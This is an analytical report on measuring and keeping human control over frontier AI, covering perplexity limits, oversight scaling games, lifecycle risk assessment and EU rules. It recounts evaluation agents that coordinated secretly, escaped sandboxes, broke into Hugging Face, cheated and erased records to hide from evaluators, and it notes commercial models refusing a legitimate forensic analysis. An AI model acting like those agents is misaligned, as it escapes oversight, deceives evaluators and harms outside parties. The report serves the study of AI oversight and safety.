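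Models may reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

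Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and Ord worries that newer models have just had more training on code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

A deeper problem with setting a limit is that nobody knows how dangerous a model with a given loss would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki concedes that the measure is remote from evaluations that a developer could act on. Perplexity therefore shows clearly that capability is rising, and how fast, but not how close it is to a dangerous level.

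### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki's article with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls the article a valuable contribution and describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

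**It misses reinforcement learning.** After pretraining comes a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the outputs that score well. This stage can greatly improve a model's reasoning and coding, but the pretraining loss does not register it. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures:

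| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the index but have almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. If developers had agreed to keep loss at or above 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

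The index is Anthropic's own, but OpenAI's published curve supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart and have very different capabilities.

**Developers can game the loss.** A company can make the loss worse without making the model less capable by changing how it trains the model or how the evaluation is formatted. Kaplan thinks avoiding a limit this way would cost a company almost nothing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the post.

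Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be very capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so the first such token in the test makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler versions would be harder to catch. Some changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at a time, might be honest research, evasion or both.

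Companies can also publish misleading figures unintentionally. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 4. If the word is one token, the loss on it is 1.39. Another company's software might split the same word into two tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 2. The second model predicts the word equally well, since ½ × ½ = ¼, but its loss per token is only 0.69. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models seem much closer to any limit. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Each company also tests on its own private code, which is why Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

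**Limiting only pretraining could make development more dangerous.** If a rule does this, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, and The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that "that may be a more dangerous path". Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for getting a high score. If the scoring is flawed, the model learns to exploit the flaw. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to protect human control could therefore shift development towards the training stage more likely to produce behaviour that threatens that control.

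### How much would a perplexity limit slow progress?

Kaplan's examples show that ability can rise while loss stays the same, but they don't show how much of all progress a limit on loss would miss. Ivanov estimated this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity, corrected for differences in tokens, and looked up the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Ivanov then used a simple equation to predict the score from perplexity and release date.

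With perplexity held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the usual pace would remain under a limit (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for code, web pages and a mixture of the two, which counts somewhat against Ord's worry about code. On these figures, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and it might do less because companies would move staff and computers to whatever the limit still allowed. Ivanov is unsure whether the finding applies to the leading closed models.

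Halving the pace could still be worthwhile. Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favour even a simple limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They have two main reservations. The first is that current pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build something smarter despite the limit. The second is overhang, the progress that builds up while a limit prevents anyone from using it. Companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods, and if these leaked or the limit ended, AI ability could jump quickly. People would then have less time to adapt their safeguards than if progress had been steady. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods.

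They are less worried about Kaplan's third point. They think the value of having any real standard, which developers could later extend to reinforcement learning, probably outweighs the harm of leaving reinforcement learning out at first. Whether it does depends on how soon developers extend the standard. If the limit stayed the same for years, Kaplan's warning would prove right.

### The combined measures

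Kaplan proposes keeping pretraining loss as a measure and adding three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He links these measures to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a waiting period after each new model finishes training. He also raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay mentions. Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others.

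This list is better because measuring the finished model deals with the problem of o3 and GPT-4.5, and because the ability to evade monitoring is the first of these quantities that concerns control directly. A model with a modest general score that can hide its actions from a monitor is a greater threat to control than a more capable model that can't hide them.

The additional measures are also much less precise than loss, as METR found when it tried to measure the speed-up in AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own work was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. A limit set at a doubling would fall in the middle of that range, so nobody could say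 whether the company had crossed it.

Outsiders could not check the finding either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions, and it disclosed which of them relied on redacted material. Even so, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic published its loss curve a month later, which gave outsiders at least one series of numbers to examine.

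Developers also need a rule for when some measures reach their limits and others don't. If a developer must stop as soon as any one of the four reaches its limit, it gains nothing by shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Averaging the four would make that shift a loophole again, because a low score on one could offset a high score on another. Stopping at the first limit will produce more false alarms, but it fits the purpose better because people can lose control through any one of these routes.

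### Is the gap the right thing to limit?

OpenAI's first principle concerns AI's ability relative to people, which perplexity alone cannot capture because it measures only the model's performance. To limit the gap in ability between a model and its overseer, developers would have to rate both on one scale and show that control weakens predictably as the gap widens.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) attempted this. Scalable oversight means using weaker but trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. The researchers treated it as a contest between a guard and a more capable model that tries to get past it. They took each model's general ability from a public chatbot ranking that uses Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger player should win about 10 times for every loss. They had models of different strengths play four games: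 Mafia, a party game about hidden identities; Debate; Wargames; and Backdoor Code, in which one model hides a flaw in a program and the other looks for it. Within each game, skill rose roughly in a straight line with general ability, except among models too weak to play competently and models so strong that extra ability no longer helped.

They used these results to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a total gap of 400 points, the estimates were:

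| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fell further as the gap grew. Small steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If three checks each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed only about half the time.

These results support OpenAI's intuition that a wider gap makes oversight less reliable, but they give much less support for using the gap as a limit. At a gap of 400 points, oversight was more than five times as likely to succeed in Debate as in Wargames, so a single limit would permit very different levels of risk depending on the task. Even the best success rate was barely above 50%, and in the worked risk budget 99% was not enough.

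The games also leave out most of what gives people control in practice. A real overseer can decide which systems an agent may reach, keep files recoverable, run the same model a thousand times in a test, and turn it off. The overseer's side of the gap can also change, since an engineer with a good monitor can supervise more than an engineer alone. This suggests rating people, tools and permissions together. Developers would then measure the share of harmful actions that this combination catches in time, which is much closer to measuring control.

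Similarly, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out to establish scaling laws for automated monitors, which would describe how their effectiveness changes as the models involved become more capable. A developer could then estimate in advance when its monitor will stop being good enough. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be less capable than the model, as long as the reasoning is legible and complete. But Pachocki expects today's auditing methods to deteriorate. If he is right, oversight could fail abruptly when models stop revealing their reasoning, even if the gap in ability between monitor and model has hardly changed.

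### Measuring ability is getting harder

All these proposals assume that somebody can still measure what a model can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on that in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and write in the rest of its title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Time horizons are hard to measure partly because they are growing so fast. The time horizon of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year. If the trend continued, the 27 hours of late 2026 would become 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing one skilled person on one task of that length would take most of two months, and a reliable test needs many tasks and several people for each. Evaluators could estimate the times instead, but then the scale would depend on guesses at the task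 lengths where the thresholds are.

A test with few hard tasks is also easy to distort. *How to game the METR plot* criticised an earlier version of the test that had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time. Each task was worth about seven percentage points, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, and companies were already training their models on such work for commercial reasons. A developer could therefore raise its score unintentionally, and the score would then overstate the model's ability at other kinds of work.

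The other difficulty is that a computer cannot check the answers to the remaining tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the open-ended work METR added in its update. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results on such work depend on who judges it, so two evaluators may put the same model on different sides of a threshold.

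These weaknesses also make it harder to describe the difference between people and AI as a single gap. The same models usually match or beat skilled people at METR's coding and optimisation tasks, which draw on the skills an agent would need to get round a safeguard in software. But they are worse than skilled people at designing a test that would reveal that an agent had done so. Developers who hope to have AI supervise AI need it to be good at designing such tests, and for now they still depend on people to do this.

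## How does risk assessment across a model's life protect human control?

A test result describes one version of a model, with the tools and permissions it had at the time. Further training then changes the model, and people give it more to do. Governments have nonetheless concentrated on the weeks before release. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the US and UK government institutes assessed models only before external deployment, and had no way to track the models companies were using internally. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show why a check at release can come too late.

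### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Agents that were supposed to work alone left messages for one another on an internal server, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of this activity came from a research prototype that the company used only internally.

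The dates below come from OpenAI's post, the technical report that OpenAI published with it, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 0 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. At about this time, a team at OpenAI notices both the messages and the internet access | 14 |
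| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the same conduct. Those on call advise that the test need not stop | 46 |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the server, and take it offline | 54 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | 56 |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | 57 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 60 |
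| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | 65 |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents with the intrusion | 69 |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models | 72–78 |

OpenAI took about 14 days to notice the messages, another 55 to understand their significance, and nine more to shut down the last known copy of the research models. That makes 78 days, or 100 counting from 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to the server.

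Most of the delay came after somebody had noticed. A team saw the messages and the internet access 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the alert of 27 June came 14 days before it. OpenAI says that the leaders who responded to the outage in July did not know about the message board or see what it meant. Under the time condition, detection in May and June left weeks to spare, but deciding what to do took up all of that time. After 8 July detection was also too slow, since the break-in came three days later and OpenAI's own alert took 11 days. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion, contained it and published an account.

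The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or data. Hugging Face may not have been the first outside target. Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) reported that agents OpenAI was testing had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months earlier.

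An assessment at release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI did not intend to release the research model. The harm resulted from the assessment process itself, since OpenAI uses tests like these to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Testing a finished product might also have made the risk look low. When OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in these tests, the rate could fall more than 100-fold once the model had the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT.

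OpenAI already had programs that monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody did on 27 June. A new rule for severe alerts may be the more promising change. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

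### Company failure or model failure?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sees neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson of the incident, but it is more worried about how companies train agents. It believes today's training can produce agents that pursue aims nobody gave them, break safety rules they have recognised, and hide what they did. The panel does not take the end of this incident as evidence that people can reliably control even today's AI agents. It adds on its web page for the brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

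Tucker and colleagues see the break-in as corporate misbehaviour and object to both the choice of case and the conclusion. They argue that treating it as a new kind of risk specific to agents sets aside the ordinary question of who built the system and what incentives they had to secure it. They also reject words that suggest intent, arguing that an agent's written reasoning only reflects which outputs are plausible given its training and input text. They think much of the brief's language ignores the panel's own caveat that "goal" means only observable behaviour.

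The panel discusses liability, their preferred remedy, but warns that it can be hard to decide what caused a harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that losses could be too large for one company to cover.

OpenAI's account gives the corporate reading a good deal of support. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Staff let a test continue after tracing an alert to it, and the company restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. People made these decisions, and a court could ask whether each was reasonable.

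The company's choices do not explain everything. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. Some agents also tried to erase or alter records to hide from the evaluator how they had got their answers. An investigator can count such acts without assuming anything about an agent's mind. Better network security would have limited the damage, but it would not have removed the agents' tendency to act this way.

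Some agents that came across the message board declined to take part, which counts somewhat against the claim by Tucker and colleagues that harmful shortcuts were simply the logical route in the conditions OpenAI had created.

Future tests could help decide between the two readings. If careless engineering was the whole problem, agents with solvable tasks, clear rules and close monitoring should rarely try to get out, and more capable models should be no harder to contain. If the panel is right, the attempts will continue even under these conditions and become harder to spot. OpenAI's 100-fold reduction favours the corporate reading for its current models, but it is not evidence about their successors, and it still leaves one attempt for every hundred there would have been.

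Few outsiders have been able to investigate directly. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) proposes a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. A developer assessing its own risks also has good reason to take a middle position, because it can examine both its own conduct and its model's behaviour and would be reckless to ignore either.

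### From planning to retirement

People can lose control of a model in different ways at each stage of its life, so the useful evidence also differs by stage. The table gives one way to organise the risk assessment.

| Stage | How people could lose control | Evidence to gather | Decision it feeds | What should reopen the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The design leaves monitoring or shutdown within the model's reach | A risk model, a forecast of abilities, a list of who can stop a run | Whether to train, and with which safeguards | A larger run or a new training method |
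| Training | Training rewards cheating or evasion | Rates of cheating, evasion and unauthorised contact at set intervals | Continue, correct or stop the run | A rising rate, or an unexpected jump in ability |
| Internal testing | Agents escape from a test with safeguards off | The model's full ability, and the results of attacks on the sandbox | Whether staff may use the model, and for what | Any escape, or a success nobody can explain |
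| Internal use | Agents sabotage safety work or use computers for purposes of their own | Permissions, computing use, and the share of activity under monitoring | Which systems agents may reach | New permissions, or many more copies |
| Release | Users get abilities that the safeguards cannot contain | A full assessment of the finished model with its safeguards | Release, restrict or withhold | A new way round a safeguard |
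| Operation and updates | A change makes earlier tests irrelevant | Incident reports, shutdown drills, tests of each new version | Continue, restrict or withdraw | Any incident, update or new tool |
| Retirement | Copies or access rights survive | An inventory of copies, credentials and dependent systems | When to shut down, and what to keep | A forgotten copy, or reuse in training |

Control is easiest to protect during planning, when nothing has to be rebuilt. A developer can put the shutdown system on separate computers, name the people who may stop a run, and check whether the test tasks can be solved. If a task still turns out to be impossible, OpenAI now wants its models to report the problem or stop safely, and it is expanding the training that rewards them for doing so.

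A model can already run code and use tools during training. The first message in the OpenAI case came from an agent in a training run, eight weeks before the agents that broke into Hugging Face regained internet access. OpenAI had records of rising misconduct but analysed them only after the incident. It now plans to set severity thresholds for each run to determine whether to contain a model immediately, correct it during training, or correct the problem before the next run.

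Internal testers have to remove safeguards to see what a model can do, so they may have the least protection when they know least about the model. They can compensate with stronger containment, but evidence about containment goes out of date, and a sandbox's success against last year's model should count for little in a test of this year's. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the incident, but its agents then combined flaws that nobody had known about. The company is now developing tools that use its own models to attack its sandboxes regularly.

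Once a developer's staff use a model in their research, the model may help produce the evidence about its own safety. Clymer and colleagues describe how a misaligned agent could falsify the results of a safety experiment, put harmful material into a later model's training data, or fail to report bad behaviour by another AI system it was grading. The developer therefore needs some evidence no agent could have altered. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies moved quickly to lock systems down after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

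At release, the number of people giving the model instructions may rise from hundreds to millions. The developer has to assess the model together with its safeguards, and should not assume that results from trained staff apply to the public. Each later update changes the product, so the developer should retest the model after adding a tool or extending its memory, even if its weights stay the same.

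Operators also need to rehearse their response to an incident, so that they don't first discover problems during an emergency, when they may not have time to fix them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, it first used commercial models, which refused because their guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, and says it finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

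A model can still pose risks after its developer tries to retire it. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research models by 23 July, but it then found another copy still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down the first model would not have removed that material. A retired model can also influence its successors if developers train new models on its outputs. OpenAI now plans to evaluate the alignment of these teacher models, even if it never releases them.

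### How each result should change the estimate

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos, Roger and colleagues, 2025) connects this kind of evidence to decisions, adapting practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under the framework, a developer identifies risks, compares them with a tolerance it has set, reduces them with safeguards, and makes particular people responsible for these steps.

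The developer applies the tolerance by turning it into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator tracks the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator tracks the safeguards, such as the share of staged escape attempts that a monitor catches. If the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator has to reach a matching level. For the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, an indicator of how many runs had reasoning monitors would have been zero.

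Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when it is least burdensome. A company also finds it easier to set a strict limit before it has a finished model to sell.

The risk budget described earlier can show how the estimate should change. It multiplied the chances that the model makes a serious attempt, that monitoring misses it and that nobody stops the model afterwards, and it allowed one model a yearly risk of 0.05 in a million. The numbers here are again illustrative.

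| Stage | New evidence | Attempt | Missed | Not stopped | Yearly risk, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Starting assumptions | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Training | Attempts are three times as common as expected | 3% | 1% | 1% | 3 |
| Internal testing | The monitor misses 4 of 200 staged attempts | 3% | 2% | 1% | 6 |
| Internal use | Half of all activity turns out to have no monitor | 3% | 51% | 1% | 153 |
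| Release | The developer has retrained the model, monitored everything and separated the shutdown system | 0.2% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Update | A new tool hides a tenth of the model's actions from the monitor | 0.2% | 11.8% | 0.1% | 0.24 |
| Retirement | Staff find a copy outside the monitoring and shutdown systems | 0.2% | 100% | 50% | 1,000 |

The estimate exceeds the limit at every stage except release, so the developer should have restricted the model or stopped work well before then. The update raises the risk from just under the limit to nearly five times the limit, although the model is no worse. The largest increases in the table come from gaps in coverage. Tripling the model's attempts triples the risk, whereas discovering that half its activity has no monitor raises it about 25-fold. A developer can look for such gaps without understanding the model's inner workings.

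Even the estimate at release is uncertain, because four misses in 200 tests are consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. A miss rate of 5% instead of 2% would raise the risk to 0.1 in a million, twice the limit. A developer that judges risk by the pessimistic end of the range should hold the model back and run more tests.

Successful tests can lower a risk estimate only slowly. If a safeguard works in all *n* tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that a shutdown fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 successful drills in a row, and the drills have to imitate a model that resists shutdown. When a safeguard fails, the estimate should be revised immediately. Suppose OpenAI had believed in early May that its agents had a 1% chance of getting past their internet restrictions. Once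 agents got past them on 26 May, OpenAI would have needed to discard that figure and redo any estimate based on it that day.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to much of this. They sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories always have to assess.

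The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes model evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle" and calls for continuous assessment of whether safeguards work. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, signatories run lighter evaluations from a model's conception through development and after release, and a full assessment just before the model goes on the market. A company could write this into its own policy using a template by METR (2025), which defines the points in development and deployment that trigger a light or full evaluation and includes estimates of when models may reach higher levels of risk.

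Those levels are the Code's risk tiers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable, rest on a model's capabilities, and exist before the assessment. The provider also writes acceptance criteria, which state when the risk in each tier is acceptable. For loss of control, a provider might use three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the model cannot get past a basic monitor. The provider accepts the risk with ordinary logging.
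- **Tier 2:** the model can get past a basic monitor but not the one the company uses. The provider accepts the risk only if people can stop the model within minutes.
- **Tier 3:** the model can get past the company's own monitor. The provider does not accept the risk.

Under the fourth commitment, as *AI Act Documents* reproduces it, signatories must use the comparison to decide whether to proceed with a model's development, release and use, so an unacceptable result can stop a model before it reaches the market. The next commitment requires safety measures throughout the model's life. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that monitoring after release should also inform the thresholds. The Code also makes companies assign responsibility for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance at every level, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator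 Risk Governance* (2025). Clear responsibilities might have helped at OpenAI, where what one team saw in May had not reached the leaders who needed it in July.

The provider chooses how much risk is acceptable, so a lenient company can set lenient criteria. CSET still sees some value in the criteria, because a company that has fixed them in advance cannot relax them just before a launch. Like other capability thresholds, the tiers are also only as good as the risk model behind them.

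Timing is another weakness. BCLP, an international law firm, reports that signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is concern that one is inadequate. On METR's latest estimate of the trend, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold over 12 months. An annual review is therefore only a backstop, and most of the protection has to come from the trigger points between reviews.

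The Code's most demanding requirements also depend on release. Providers must carry out the full assessment and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model just before it goes on the market. Neither duty would have applied to OpenAI's research prototype. The commitments mention development and use, but it is much less clear how far they apply to a model that a company never offers to anyone.

### When AI agents do the research

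Internal use becomes riskier as agents take over the work of building AI. Clymer and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government, who broadly agreed on two thresholds and four recommendations.

A company reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. No company will run that experiment, so it has to rely on signs such as how much code the agents write unaided and how helpful staff find them. Before this point, developers should:

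1. thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their AI systems and how they establish that the systems are safe, even as agents take over the work;
2. have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting a training run without permission.

The second threshold is the point at which agents could rapidly bring AI to catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to cause tens of millions of deaths. "Rapidly" means within about a year, with the help of only a handful of people with generic technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues say that AI may never reach this threshold. Before it does, developers should:

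3. quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally;
4. have security strong enough to stop outsiders, staff and AI systems themselves from stealing critical AI software.

The OpenAI incident was much less severe than the disasters these recommendations address, but it involved some of the same weaknesses. Agents pooled computing power across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, the kind of misuse the second recommendation covers. OpenAI told the public of its involvement 56 days after its team first saw the agents on the internet. A similar delay would matter far more at the second threshold, where a model might improve considerably in two months and a government would have that much less time to prepare.

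Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so crossing one doesn't oblige a company to stop. That makes the recommendations easier to accept but less protective of human control. A developer could turn them into triggers by refusing to give agents more research work until it meets the first two, and checking this each time it extends their permissions.

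They also warned in April 2025 that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that started that month would still not be ready in April 2027. The same paper projected that by early 2027 agents might complete software tasks that take a person a full working week. METR's figure was 27 hours in November 2026, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months it would reach a working week in about January 2027.

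## How could anyone tell whether control is being retained?

Many policies call for human oversight of AI, but they rarely say how to measure it. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that human oversight had yet to become a measurable requirement. Dozens of governance instruments are in use, but few include a way to measure whether they work in practice. The panel also found that people lack reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems, and it called the institutions that could independently assess such systems "embryonic". There is therefore no agreed way to check a company's claim that people control its agents.

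### What would a valid measure have to show?

A valid measure of control gets worse when control gets worse. Suppose a company switched off its monitor for a week. It would probably record fewer incidents, because nobody would notice them, so the incident count would appear to improve. But if testers had hidden 50 harmful actions in that week's work, the share that somebody stopped in time would fall close to zero.

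Each part of the criterion needs its own evidence:

| Part of the criterion | What a measure has to show | A test that could show it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | The agent's behaviour changes when people's reasons change, and a particular person understands the agent well enough to answer for it | Change the purpose of a task and see whether the agent's choices change. Ask the responsible person to predict what the agent will do in new cases, and score the predictions | Signed approvals, or staff who say they feel in control |
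| Effective | Somebody or something stops harmful actions before the harm is permanent | Stage harmful actions without warning and time the response from the first step to the stop | A stop button that works in a demonstration |
| Sufficient | The chance of failure is within the limit, even at the pessimistic end of the estimate | Run enough realistic trials to put an upper bound on the failure rate | A period without accidents |

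The prediction test is a way to measure understanding. In the earlier example, the team leader approved the new monitor after reading only a one-page summary. If the leader could predict the monitor's verdicts on new logs no better than a colleague who had never heard of it, the leader's approval would be very weak evidence of human control.

Measuring whether people retain control of a model is different from measuring what the model can do. The pretraining loss that Kaplan published, for instance, would be the same whether or not Anthropic's staff could stop the model.

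### A precedent from driving

Researchers who study automated cars have gone furthest in trying to measure meaningful control directly. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. They recorded what the drivers did, asked them to rate each drive, and had them answer open questions in writing at the end.

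The drivers wore virtual reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h on a rural two-way road, where drivers had to overtake nine slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic. Each driver completed one drive by hand and eight with automated steering, four in each of two modes. In shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel all the time. In traded control, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough, then gave the driver full control.

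At some point in every automated drive, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist. The car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened.

After each drive, participants scored seven statements from 1 to 10. Five, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle", were based on the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed for meaningful control. The other two covered safety and trust. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these scores and the drivers' behaviour, for example that drivers who reacted faster would feel more in control.

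The data confirmed one of the 15 predictions: the more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control. That result may be luck, since the chance that at least one of 15 tests would look this strong by accident is roughly 20%, compared with about 1.5% for the confirmed link.

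The choice of mode had clearer effects on behaviour. Under shared control, drivers reacted faster, used less force and kept a longer time margin before a collision. They also reported a greater sense of control. This makes the reaction-time result harder to explain, because complacency alone would have slowed reactions in the mode where people felt more in control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control.

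The study presents its findings as preliminary evidence about the method. The participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's student and research community, and the study did not measure whether the car stayed within moral limits on its use. The simulated car followed a fixed path and could not adapt to anyone, yet some drivers felt that it understood them. An engineer who supervises fluent, agreeable frontier AI agents is at least as likely to feel this, so a staff survey about control also needs a behavioural test.

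### Anthropic's three measurements

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, a Chinese news report by 杨, lists the main figures.

| What Anthropic measured | Definition | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI research done by AI | The share of research work that Claude "leads", meaning that people give high-level instructions and supervise while Claude does most of the work | About 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February |
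| Oversight of agents' actions | The share of agents' decisions that automated monitoring blocks as they happen | About 0.002%, or 1 in 47,000, of more than a billion decisions in August |
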